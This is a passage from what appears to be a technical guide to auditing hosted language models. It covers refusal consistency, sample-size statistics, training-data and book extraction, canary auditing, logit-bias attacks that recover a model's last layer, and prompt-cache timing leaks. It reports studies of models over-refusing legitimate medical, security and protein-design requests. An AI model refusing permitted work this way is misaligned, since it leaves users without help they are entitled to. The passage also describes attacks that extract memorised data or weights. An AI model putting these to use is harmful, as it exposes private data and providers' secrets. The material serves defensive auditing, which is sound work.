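Larsen ran small models on an A100 graphics processor, with full control over the temperature and the seed. A hosted endpoint may ignore the seed or fix the temperature, and its platform may add a filter. Larger models may behave differently. Larsen's percentages are good evidence that refusals can vary, but they can't serve as estimates for a commercial service.

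*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) also found variation in newer open models of up to 27 billion parameters, though under harsher conditions. The study selected prompts that each of seven models refused at temperature 0, then drew ten replies to each prompt at temperature 2.0. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Many prompts in the full test set were harmless, so some of these replies were improvements on refusing.

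The evidence on hosted models is mixed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested models by asking them to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in another, and its behaviour varied even at temperature 0. The drop from six refusals to three could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.45), so these figures can't show that the model became less likely to refuse.

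Other hosted models refuse very consistently. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each at temperature 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 made different decisions in only 6 of 703 paired replies. If either version had often changed its decision between tries, many more pairs would have differed.

### The same model on different platforms

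A model's refusals could also differ between platforms because the platforms may use different filters. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that different hosts of an open model may also offer different variants of it. Few published studies compare one model's refusals across cloud platforms, and the closest 2026 results measure something slightly different.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compares the repeatability of seven models, each accessed through two routes. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 4 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own API and on none through Amazon Bedrock, with the same version and settings. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.125). The full text of the replies is stronger evidence of a difference between routes, because it changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic and 2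 through Bedrock. The experiment found no difference in labels between routes for the other six models. The labels concerned medical documents, so differences in refusals would need a separate test.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* compares refusals on a website and through an API. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the pseudo-scientific text in all 15 runs on the website, but through the API the same version never refused and gave the same score every time. Chat websites usually add a system prompt, which may explain the difference. A scan of the API would have missed the website's refusals.

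Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through other providers' services. They attribute this to the whole access path, including any filters, and not to the model's weights alone. One of their reasons is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy". But the judges assigned that code after reading the replies, so it can't show whether a filter or the model refused. The comparison is also between different models, so a customer can't use it to predict what would happen if the same Claude model moved to another platform.

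### A protocol for a hosted endpoint

A tester can adapt Larsen's design by sending each prompt 20 times at the temperature the application will use, keeping the model version, provider, system prompt and maximum reply length the same. The system prompt needs particular care. When Weidener and colleagues tried four neutral or restrictive wordings on five models, the refusal rates of the non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points.

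Sending the whole list of prompts 20 times, with every try in a new conversation, is better than sending one prompt 20 times before moving to the next. If the platform's filter fails for five minutes, the failure then affects a few tries of many prompts rather than every try of one.

The tester should give every try one of these labels:

| Outcome | Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt blocked by a filter | The platform's block signal, with no model output | Count as a refusal by the service |
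| Reply blocked by a filter | The platform's block signal after the model ran | Count as a refusal by the service, not by the model |
| Refusal by the model | Normal end of reply; the judge finds a refusal | Count for both |
| Partial answer or compliance | Normal end of reply; the judge finds some help | Keep the two labels separate |
| Answer from another model | A different model name in the response | Report separately |
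| Transport failure | Timeout, server error or exceeded quota | Send again, and report the number |
| No verdict | The judge refuses or gives an unreadable label | Have a person read the reply |

The first three rows follow the distinction between system-level and model-level refusals in *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text. The proportions of each type vary widely between studies. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models through OpenRouter; 2% returned filter errors and 77% returned refusals in the model's own words. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test that hides logic problems in stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Kimi K3 had no filter blocks in the same test but lost 157 attempts to transport failures.

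The row for answers from another model covers a fallback that Anthropic offers. According to *Permission Denied* (2026), when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead, and the researchers' software asked for this fallback in each request. By contrast, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) logged 1,945 refusals in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* and found no sign of the fallback. The API named Fable 5 every time. The difference may come from how each team set up its requests. If the fallback runs and the tester doesn't record the model's name, an answer from Opus 4.8 looks like inconsistent behaviour by Fable 5.

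Suppose a prompt is sent 20 times. The model refuses 11 times, a filter blocks 6 of its replies, and the other 3 replies comply. The service refuses 17 times (85%), but the model refuses only 11 times (55%), because it has probably begun to give a harmful answer in the six replies that the filter blocks. If a customer moved the model to a platform without the filter, the user could receive up to 9 compliant answers in 20 tries. If the filter had instead blocked those six prompts before the model ran, the model's response to them would be unknown, and its refusal rate would be 11 out of 14.

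The SSI also depends on this choice. Counting filter blocks and model refusals together gives a largest category of 17 out of 20 and an SSI of 0.85, which is stable by Larsen's definition. Counting them separately gives 11 out of 20, or 0.55. Both values are correct, but a report has to state which one it uses, because the first measures what users see and the second measures how the service produces it.

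### How many tries are enough

Let p be the probability that one try produces a failure, such as a compliant answer to a harmful request. The probability that a try does not fail is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the probability that none of n tries fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For this chance to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must be no greater than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of tries:

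n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 this is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, so a failure that happens 1% of the time needs 299 tries. The table gives the result for other probabilities.

| Failure probability per try | Chance of at least one failure in 20 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Sending the same request twenty times will usually reveal a failure that happens one time in ten, but will usually miss one that happens one time in a hundred.

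The same formula gives an upper bound when a scan finds nothing. If 20 tries produce no failures, the tester looks for the largest p that would still give this result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If a model refuses all 20 times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. A model that complies with a harmful request one time in eight would still refuse all 20 times in about 7% of tests. The bound is roughly 3/n when there are no failures in n tries, which gives 15% for 20 tries and 1% for 300. With garak's default of five replies per prompt, the exact bound is 45%. A single failure in 20 tries shows that the model can fail and raises the bound to about 22%.

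Comparing two platforms takes more tries than finding one failure. A tester needs about 120 independent tries on each platform to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% refusal rate from a 15% one at the usual 5% significance level. With twenty tries on each, the tester would detect only very large differences.

All of these numbers assume that the tries are independent, and on a hosted endpoint they often aren't. At temperature 0 a model may return the same text every time, so 20 tries may contain no more information than one. The same is true if an application caches its replies. If the model or the filter changes partway through a scan, p changes too, and the result is an average of two systems.

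Pooling replies from different prompts also breaks the assumption if each prompt is tried several times. Howard and colleagues found that, on average, 91.9% of replies at temperature 2.0 preserved the model's original refusal. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal, ten replies would reveal a failure for 57% of prompts. The highest observed share for any model was 38.2%. Incoherent replies explain part of the gap, because they lower the 91.9% figure but don't count towards the 38.2%. The rest of the gap suggests that some prompts fail often and others almost never.

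A tester can allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If each prompt has m replies, and r is the correlation between two replies to the same prompt, then:

effective sample size = total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 40 prompts, 20 replies each and r = 0.5, the 800 replies are equivalent to 800/10.5, or about 76, independent ones. To estimate the average failure rate over a large population of prompts, drawing 299 prompts at random and sending each once is more efficient. Testing whether one particular prompt can ever succeed requires sending that prompt all 299 times.

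### Refusing legitimate requests

A refusal test needs legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because a service that refuses everything is perfectly consistent but useless. XSTest, an early test of this kind by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts in ten categories, with wording that resembles unsafe requests. A question about how to kill a stalled computer process would be one example. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

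RefusalBench uses the same idea with more closely matched prompts. Its prompts come in groups of three that request the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless requests and 81.7% of the most dangerous group. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% and 95.3%, so it refused more of the dangerous requests than Grok but barely distinguished them from the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every request in the most dangerous group, so a customer who tracked only those requests would have missed the change.

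Wrongful refusals can make a capable model look weak. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on medical exam questions and other biomedical tests. It refused 222 of the 1,273 exam questions in MedQA. Its accuracy was 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong answers and 96.6% with refusals excluded. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. It answered two of the three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, but refused the third.

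The researchers then sent the 1,115 refused cases again with a more neutral prompt, and the model answered 104 of them (9.3%). These answers could be due to the new wording or to giving each case another try. Sending half the cases again with the original prompt would have separated the two effects. Wording can affect refusals. In an example from *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), three leading models refused a request and then complied when only the introduction changed.

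Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers block many benign security uses "out of an abundance of caution", as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. For a customer who defends networks, these refusals are still a failure of the service.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured how often models refused defenders' requests, using 2,390 real exchanges from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests outright. The rate was 43.8% for strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for analysing logs. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a prompt contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

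Campbell also reports that removing statements of authorisation from refused prompts lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that telling a model "I'm on the blue team" can backfire. But Campbell does not explain why the starting rate was 21.8% rather than 100%, given that the prompts were chosen because a model had refused them. Most of the refusals may not have recurred on a second try, which would make the original 12.2% a noisy measure of which requests models refuse.

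Campbell published this work with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, by three of the company's staff (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, November 2026), describes a larger test of the opposite failure. The test covered six models and used 1,849 human-written prompts, spanning eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to help. A judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. In September 2026 the worst model, which has openly available weights, produced a violation on 44% of prompts. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%.

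These rates measure harmful help, not how often the same models refused legitimate requests. A rate under 1% means at most 18 violations in 1,849 prompts, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies could account for all of them. If Scale sent each prompt only once, the low rate is also weak evidence about any single prompt, since one that fails 5% of the time would probably pass a single try. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need it.

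Oathout and colleagues treat the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and their scoring method is useful for measuring it. Graders first rate the request without seeing the reply, because a harmless reply can make a request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. To find excessive caution, the team writes four versions of a request on the same topic, each with a different level of risk, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. FORTRESS, an earlier benchmark from Scale Labs, also scores each model separately for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. A customer could apply the four-version method to a hosted endpoint by sending each version 20 times and recording filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals, which would show whether the model or the platform is refusing legitimate requests.

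## Leakage from the model: memorised text and part of the weights

The delivery-note test looked for a canary that the tester had put in the system prompt. A language model can also leak text that it memorised during training, or some of its weights. Researchers extracted memorised text from ChatGPT in 2023 and part of the weights of several OpenAI models in 2024. The companies involved have since blocked those methods or made them more expensive, but other leaks remain possible.

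### Memorised text in ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. Earlier work had extracted training data from base models, which have learned only to continue a text. When the researchers gave such models random fragments from the web, some of the continuations were copies of training documents. A chat model answers the user instead of continuing the fragment, so they adapted the method for ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a memorised passage, which made it look more private than any open model in the study.

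The researchers then found a type of prompt that made the model abandon its chat style and produce text resembling its training data. This raised the rate of memorised text about 150-fold. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, including personal contact details, computer code and whole poems. The longest exceeded 4,000 characters. The researchers estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as much.

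In a follow-up test, the researchers gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had already extracted from it, and asked it to finish them. It completed only 3.5% exactly, while a related model with less chat training completed 75%. ChatGPT had certainly memorised these passages, because it had already printed them, but this ordinary test missed nearly all of them. If a customer gives a hosted chat model the openings of known documents and it doesn't complete them, that is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't memorised them.

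Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Of the production models they tried, their method worked only on gpt-3.5-turbo, so it is of historical interest, but checking the results is still difficult.

### Checking whether text is memorised

A model can invent a street address, phone number or access key that looks just like a memorised one, so the tester has to find the same text elsewhere to confirm that the model memorised it. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by merging four public training datasets into nine terabytes of mostly web text. They then searched it for exact copies of the model's output. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one very large machine.

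They counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long and varied enough to rule out things like lists of numbers. To choose this length, they measured how far news articles written after the largest datasets were compiled overlapped with them by coincidence. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe.

This rule makes false positives unlikely but misses many real leaks. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 pieces of output and found 150 on the web, while the nine-terabyte collection contained only 70. The figure of 10,000 passages is therefore a lower bound.

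Personal details are harder to check than long passages because they are much shorter than 50 tokens, so a model could produce a match, such as a common name, by chance. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in the collection. These were 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information. The details in the rest may have been invented, or may have been real but from pages that the collection lacked. If a scan turns up what looks like a working access key, the tester should ask its supposed owner whether it is real, because trying the key could itself be unauthorised access.

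Even an exact match with a training document may not show memorisation, because a capable model can predict some text it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They gave it the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of comparable passages from outside it. Prediction alone would therefore account for roughly 24% of the apparent leaks. The researchers conclude that every extraction test needs matched controls, meaning similar texts that the model can't have memorised.

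### Books from newer models

Later research has recovered much longer texts. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They supplied a short piece of each book's opening and compared everything the model then produced with the full text. Only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words counted. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

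| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used no jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. The table does not rank the models by risk, because the settings differed between models and each row shows a single run. Extraction also worked unusually well on Harry Potter; most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Even the 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words.

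The researchers did not have the companies' training data, so their evidence for memorisation is the length of the matches and a control test on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. The method failed on that novel at the first step. The 100-word rule also excluded imitations. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones* that a casual reader could have mistaken for the original, but it contained no matching passage long enough to count. The method still worked on some of the systems when the researchers checked again on 9 December 2025, but that result does not show whether it works on the models that have replaced them.

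Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on the customer's own examples, can also make the model reproduce text from its original training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### Planting canaries in fine-tuning data

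Verification is much easier when customers check whether a fine-tuned model leaks their own data. They still have only black-box access to the model, but they supply the training file and can plant canaries in it. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this method and applied it to Smart Compose, a Google production model trained on billions of sequences.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a value must appear in the training data before a model repeats it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small open models, each value between 1 and 50 times, and held back 1,000 similar values as controls. After training, they gave each model the text that preceded a planted value and checked whether the reply contained the value.

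The models differed widely in how often a value had to appear in training before they leaked it. Llama 3.2 1B returned 16.4% of the values that appeared 5 times in its training data, 64.4% of those that appeared 10 times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 2B returned 46.9% at 5 appearances, while Gemma 3 1B returned 7.7% at 20 and 61.7% at 50. Each frequency group contained different values, so some groups might have been easier to learn. To check this, the researchers trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 values at several frequencies, and recovery rose from zero at 1 appearance to 98% at 50.

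Noor and colleagues also tested two protections. Gradient clipping limits how much one example can change the model at each step. It delayed leaks in some models, but Gemma 3 returned more of the most frequent values with clipping (83.3%) than without it. Differentially private training adds random noise to the clipped updates. Models trained this way returned none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts, but Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 79% to 47%. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can use differentially private training only if the platform offers it.

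All four models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so a customer can't apply these percentages to a large commercial model, but the method transfers. Suppose the supplier of machine parts from the earlier example fine-tunes a hosted model on old customer emails, many of which repeat the same people's contact details. The supplier could test for leaks as follows:

1. Generate 400 random codes in a realistic format and write a different sentence to precede each one.
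2. Choose 200 codes at random to plant and keep the other 200 as controls. Divide the planted codes into four groups of 50, which will appear 1, 5, 10 and 50 times.
3. Replace ordinary training examples with the planted ones and shuffle the file. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses this procedure, which keeps the amount of training data constant.
4. Fine-tune a trial copy of the model, since the planted codes would otherwise end up in the model that customers use.
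5. Send each of the 400 sentences without its code ten times, and count a hit when the exact code appears in a reply.

The results for each group show roughly how many repetitions the supplier's data can safely contain. Even if the model returns none of the 50 codes in a group, the true recovery rate could be as high as about 6% (95% upper bound). The test assumes that an attacker knows the sentence before the code and asks for it plainly. A better attack might recover more, as the ChatGPT study showed.

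### The exposure measure

A model may have partly learned a code without ever printing it. *The Secret Sharer* measures this with exposure, which compares the planted code with all the other codes that could have stood in its place. The tester ranks every candidate by the probability the model gives it. In the form used by *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), the measure is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

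Suppose the canary is a four-digit code, which gives 10,000 candidates, and the model ranks it 40th:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(40) ≈ 13.29 − 5.32 = 7.97

If the model ranked the code first, the code's exposure would be 13.29, the maximum for four digits. The maximum for six digits is 19.93, so a tester can compare exposures only between canaries with the same number of possible values.

An exposure of 8 can arise by chance, because a code the model has never seen has a 40 in 10,000 (0.4%) chance of ranking 40th or better. Among 200 planted codes, about one would reach that level by chance, so the tester should look for a general rise in exposure across a group rather than a single high value.

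High exposure is evidence that the training data influenced the model, but it poorly predicts which values will leak. In tests by Noor and colleagues, a randomly chosen value that their models returned had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unreturned value about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A customer who wants to know what an attacker could obtain has to query the model for the values.

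### Testing without log-probabilities

To rank 10,000 codes, the tester needs the model's probability for text the tester supplies. OpenAI's interface once returned log-probabilities for the words of a prompt, but the company removed that option in 2023. Later interfaces return them only for generated tokens, if at all. According to company documents cited in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI's chat interface offers the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but not for GPT-5, and Anthropic's interface offers none. A customer therefore can't calculate exposure directly on most hosted models.

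The customer can still count how often each code appears in the replies and compare the count with the controls. Cooper and colleagues give a general rule for this:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

If a planted code appears in two of its ten replies and none of the 200 controls appears, p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The supplier can be fairly confident that the model memorised this code. But if the supplier applies the same standard to all 200 planted codes, it should expect up to one false alarm.

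Controls matter most when the secret is guessable. A model will almost never produce a random 12-character code by chance, but it could guess an email address made up of a person's name and their employer's domain. Without controls, the supplier would mistake these guesses for leaks.

Counting the replies that contain memorised text misses passages that the model very rarely reproduces. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some book passages that it would reproduce with a probability as low as one in 10²⁷. Only someone with access to the model's probabilities could detect these passages. They pose little danger through an ordinary endpoint, because no attacker could send enough requests to see one. The researchers therefore now call a text extractable only if the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of requests.

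### How output scores reveal a model's width

Log-probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to recover the last layer of commercial models.

Just before a model picks a token, it holds a list of *d* numbers, x, that summarises the text so far. The number *d* is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns, and multiplying it by x gives every token a score, called a logit:

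z = Wx

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, in which case z is a list of 100,000 scores. But the model calculates all of them from the *d* numbers in x, so every possible z is a combination of the same *d* columns of W, and the possible values of z span at most *d* dimensions.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2, and its matrix makes the third score the sum of the other two. One prompt produces the scores (2, 3, 5) and another produces (1, 4, 5). A third produces (4, 1, 5), which is three times the first list minus twice the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, so an outsider who sees only the scores can conclude that the width is 2.

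The same method works on real models. The tester collects score lists from many prompts and counts how many are independent of each other. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, each new prompt added a dimension until there were about 2,048, and further prompts added none. Because of rounding, the later lists are never exact combinations of the earlier ones, so the researchers looked for the point where the contribution of each extra dimension suddenly drops to the level of rounding noise.

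Commercial interfaces did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it had a setting called logit bias, which let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By raising a few tokens at a time into the top five, the researchers could collect log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the researchers could subtract the bias they had added to recover the tokens' original relative scores.

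OpenAI gave permission for the experiments, which covered five models. (Microsoft, by contrast, forbids its customers to extract training data or weights.) These were the results:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
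| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently discovered the same weakness, which they described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

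The extracted layer has limited use. For any invertible matrix G, (WG)(G⁻¹x) equals Wx, so many different matrices would produce identical scores, and the attacker can't tell which one the model uses. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers below, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last one. The width is more informative because it gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

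### Restricting the interface

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested removing logit bias, adding noise to the scores, or stopping users from combining logit bias with log-probabilities in one request. Forbidding the combination makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but an attacker can still work out the scores from the tokens the model outputs.

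*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and returned the log-probability of only the chosen token. OpenAI, however, returns 20 log-probabilities, and in June 2025 *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still listed logit bias among the features of OpenAI's interface. A tester should therefore check what each endpoint returns.

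Hiding log-probabilities isn't enough if the endpoint still accepts logit bias. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows that rounding when the bias is added can reveal the original scores, even if the endpoint returns only the chosen token. In a test on a small model with a width of 64, the method recovered the complete last layer, again in transformed form.

The attack is far less practical when only log-probabilities are available. Ellis and colleagues estimated the widths of 32 open models from one log-probability per token. Their estimates were exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12, with an average error of 23%. For models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an approximate width would cost over $200,000, while Carlini and colleagues got an exact one for $800 or less.

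These restrictions also affect people who aren't trying to steal a model. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes how customers can use logit bias to adapt a model they can't retrain, for example to shorten its reasoning or make its output format stricter. Outside auditors lose more, because the full score lists that reveal a company's secrets also let auditors and customers check the company's claims. Finlayson and colleagues showed that an outsider can use these lists to detect certain kinds of unannounced model update and to identify which model produced an output.

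Log-probabilities carry their own privacy risk. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that the top 20 scores can be used to predict, better than chance, details of the input that the query did not ask about. This is a reason to return fewer scores, but not necessarily to hide them all.

Removing logit bias while keeping the log-probability of each chosen token looks like a reasonable compromise. It blocks the cheap attacks on the last layer, and an auditor can still compare an endpoint's log-probabilities with those of a trusted copy. The auditor would lose the full score lists that Finlayson and colleagues relied on, and customers still couldn't calculate the exposure of a canary. A provider could make that calculation possible by returning log-probabilities for supplied text only to the customer who fine-tuned the model. That customer would learn how strongly the model had memorised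 the canaries but, without logit bias, could not cheaply read the scores of the whole vocabulary.

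## Leakage between customers: prompt-cache timing and encrypted traffic

Memorised text can leak from a model wherever it runs, but two other leaks come from the hosting service. If a platform reuses its work on one customer's prompt to answer another's, the second customer may be able to tell that someone has already sent the same text. Anyone watching the encrypted traffic between a customer and a platform may also be able to guess what a conversation is about from the size and timing of the packets.

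### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster reply

A model must process the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its reply. For each token, it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it reuses when processing later tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, these results depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 4,750 tokens therefore have the same keys and values for those tokens, even if the rest of the prompts differ.

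Prompt caching stores these values so that the server doesn't have to calculate them again. If a 5,000-token prompt arrives and the cache already holds the values for its first 4,750 tokens, the server processes only the last 250, and the first token of the reply arrives sooner. The match must be exact and start at the beginning of the prompt.

This becomes a leak if customers share a cache. Suppose a law firm regularly sends a long confidential contract template to a hosted model. A competitor with a copy could send the same template and measure the delay. A fast reply would suggest that someone had used the template recently, although it wouldn't show who.

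### A test with two accounts

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They controlled both accounts, one playing the victim and the other the attacker. Their prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, so there was practically no chance that another customer had sent the same text. They collected two samples of delays:

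1. For a possible cache hit, the victim's account sent a random prompt between 1 and 25 times. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.
2. For a cache miss, the researchers sent a new random prompt that no one had sent before.

They limited each reply to one token, so the total response time was also the delay to the first token. Each sample had 250 delays, collected in random order so that a busy hour on the server would affect both samples.

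The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, as they would if the victim's requests never affected the attacker's delays. The researchers tested it with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the delay at which the samples differ most. If 60% of the possible hits but only 25% of the misses arrive within 400 milliseconds, the gap at that point is 35 percentage points. With *n* delays in each sample and a largest gap of D, the probability of a gap at least this big under the null hypothesis is approximately:

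p ≈ e^(−n × D²)

Gu and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis only if p was below 10⁻⁸, and used a stricter threshold when they ran several versions of a test. With 250 delays per sample, p falls below 10⁻⁸ when the gap reaches about 27 points.

They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache among all their customers on at least one model. At Azure and OpenAI, this was an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only among users in the same organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

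The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the study appeared. The test had also shown that this model processes each token without using the tokens after it, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Only models of that type can reuse the cached start of a prompt when the ending differs.

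A negative result is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from its cache. These counts confirmed that the researchers had produced cache hits, but the delays did not differ significantly. The test also found nothing at eight other providers, including Amazon Bedrock and Google, and some of the eight may have been caching prompts at the time.

### How noise raises the number of requests

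The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's embedding model 25 times and published OpenAI's server timings. Six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and most of the others took 76 to 127, so a cache hit saved roughly 60 milliseconds. A customer who times replies on their own computer also measures network delay, which varies.

Suppose that hits and misses both follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ, and that their averages are 60 milliseconds apart. If Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the largest gap is:

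D = 2Φ(60 / 2σ) − 1

Setting p to 10⁻⁸ in the earlier formula gives n = 18.4/D², the sample size at which a gap of this size just reaches the threshold:

| Standard deviation of the delay | Largest gap | Delays needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 87 points | About 25 |
| 50 milliseconds | 45 points | About 90 |
| 100 milliseconds | 24 points | About 330 |
| 200 milliseconds | 12 points | About 1,300 |

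A sample of 250 delays is plenty when the noise is 50 milliseconds, but would probably fail to detect the cache when the noise is 100 milliseconds. Once the noise is much larger than the time saved by caching, doubling the noise quadruples the number of delays needed.

Misses among the supposed hits have the same effect. Only 6 of the 25 identical requests seem to have hit the cache, probably because OpenAI spread them over several servers with separate caches. If only a quarter of the attempts hit, the gap shrinks to a quarter and the test needs sixteen times as many delay measurements. Sending the victim's prompt 25 times puts it on more servers but also raises the cost. A complete test of this kind used about 34 million tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

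### Counting cached tokens

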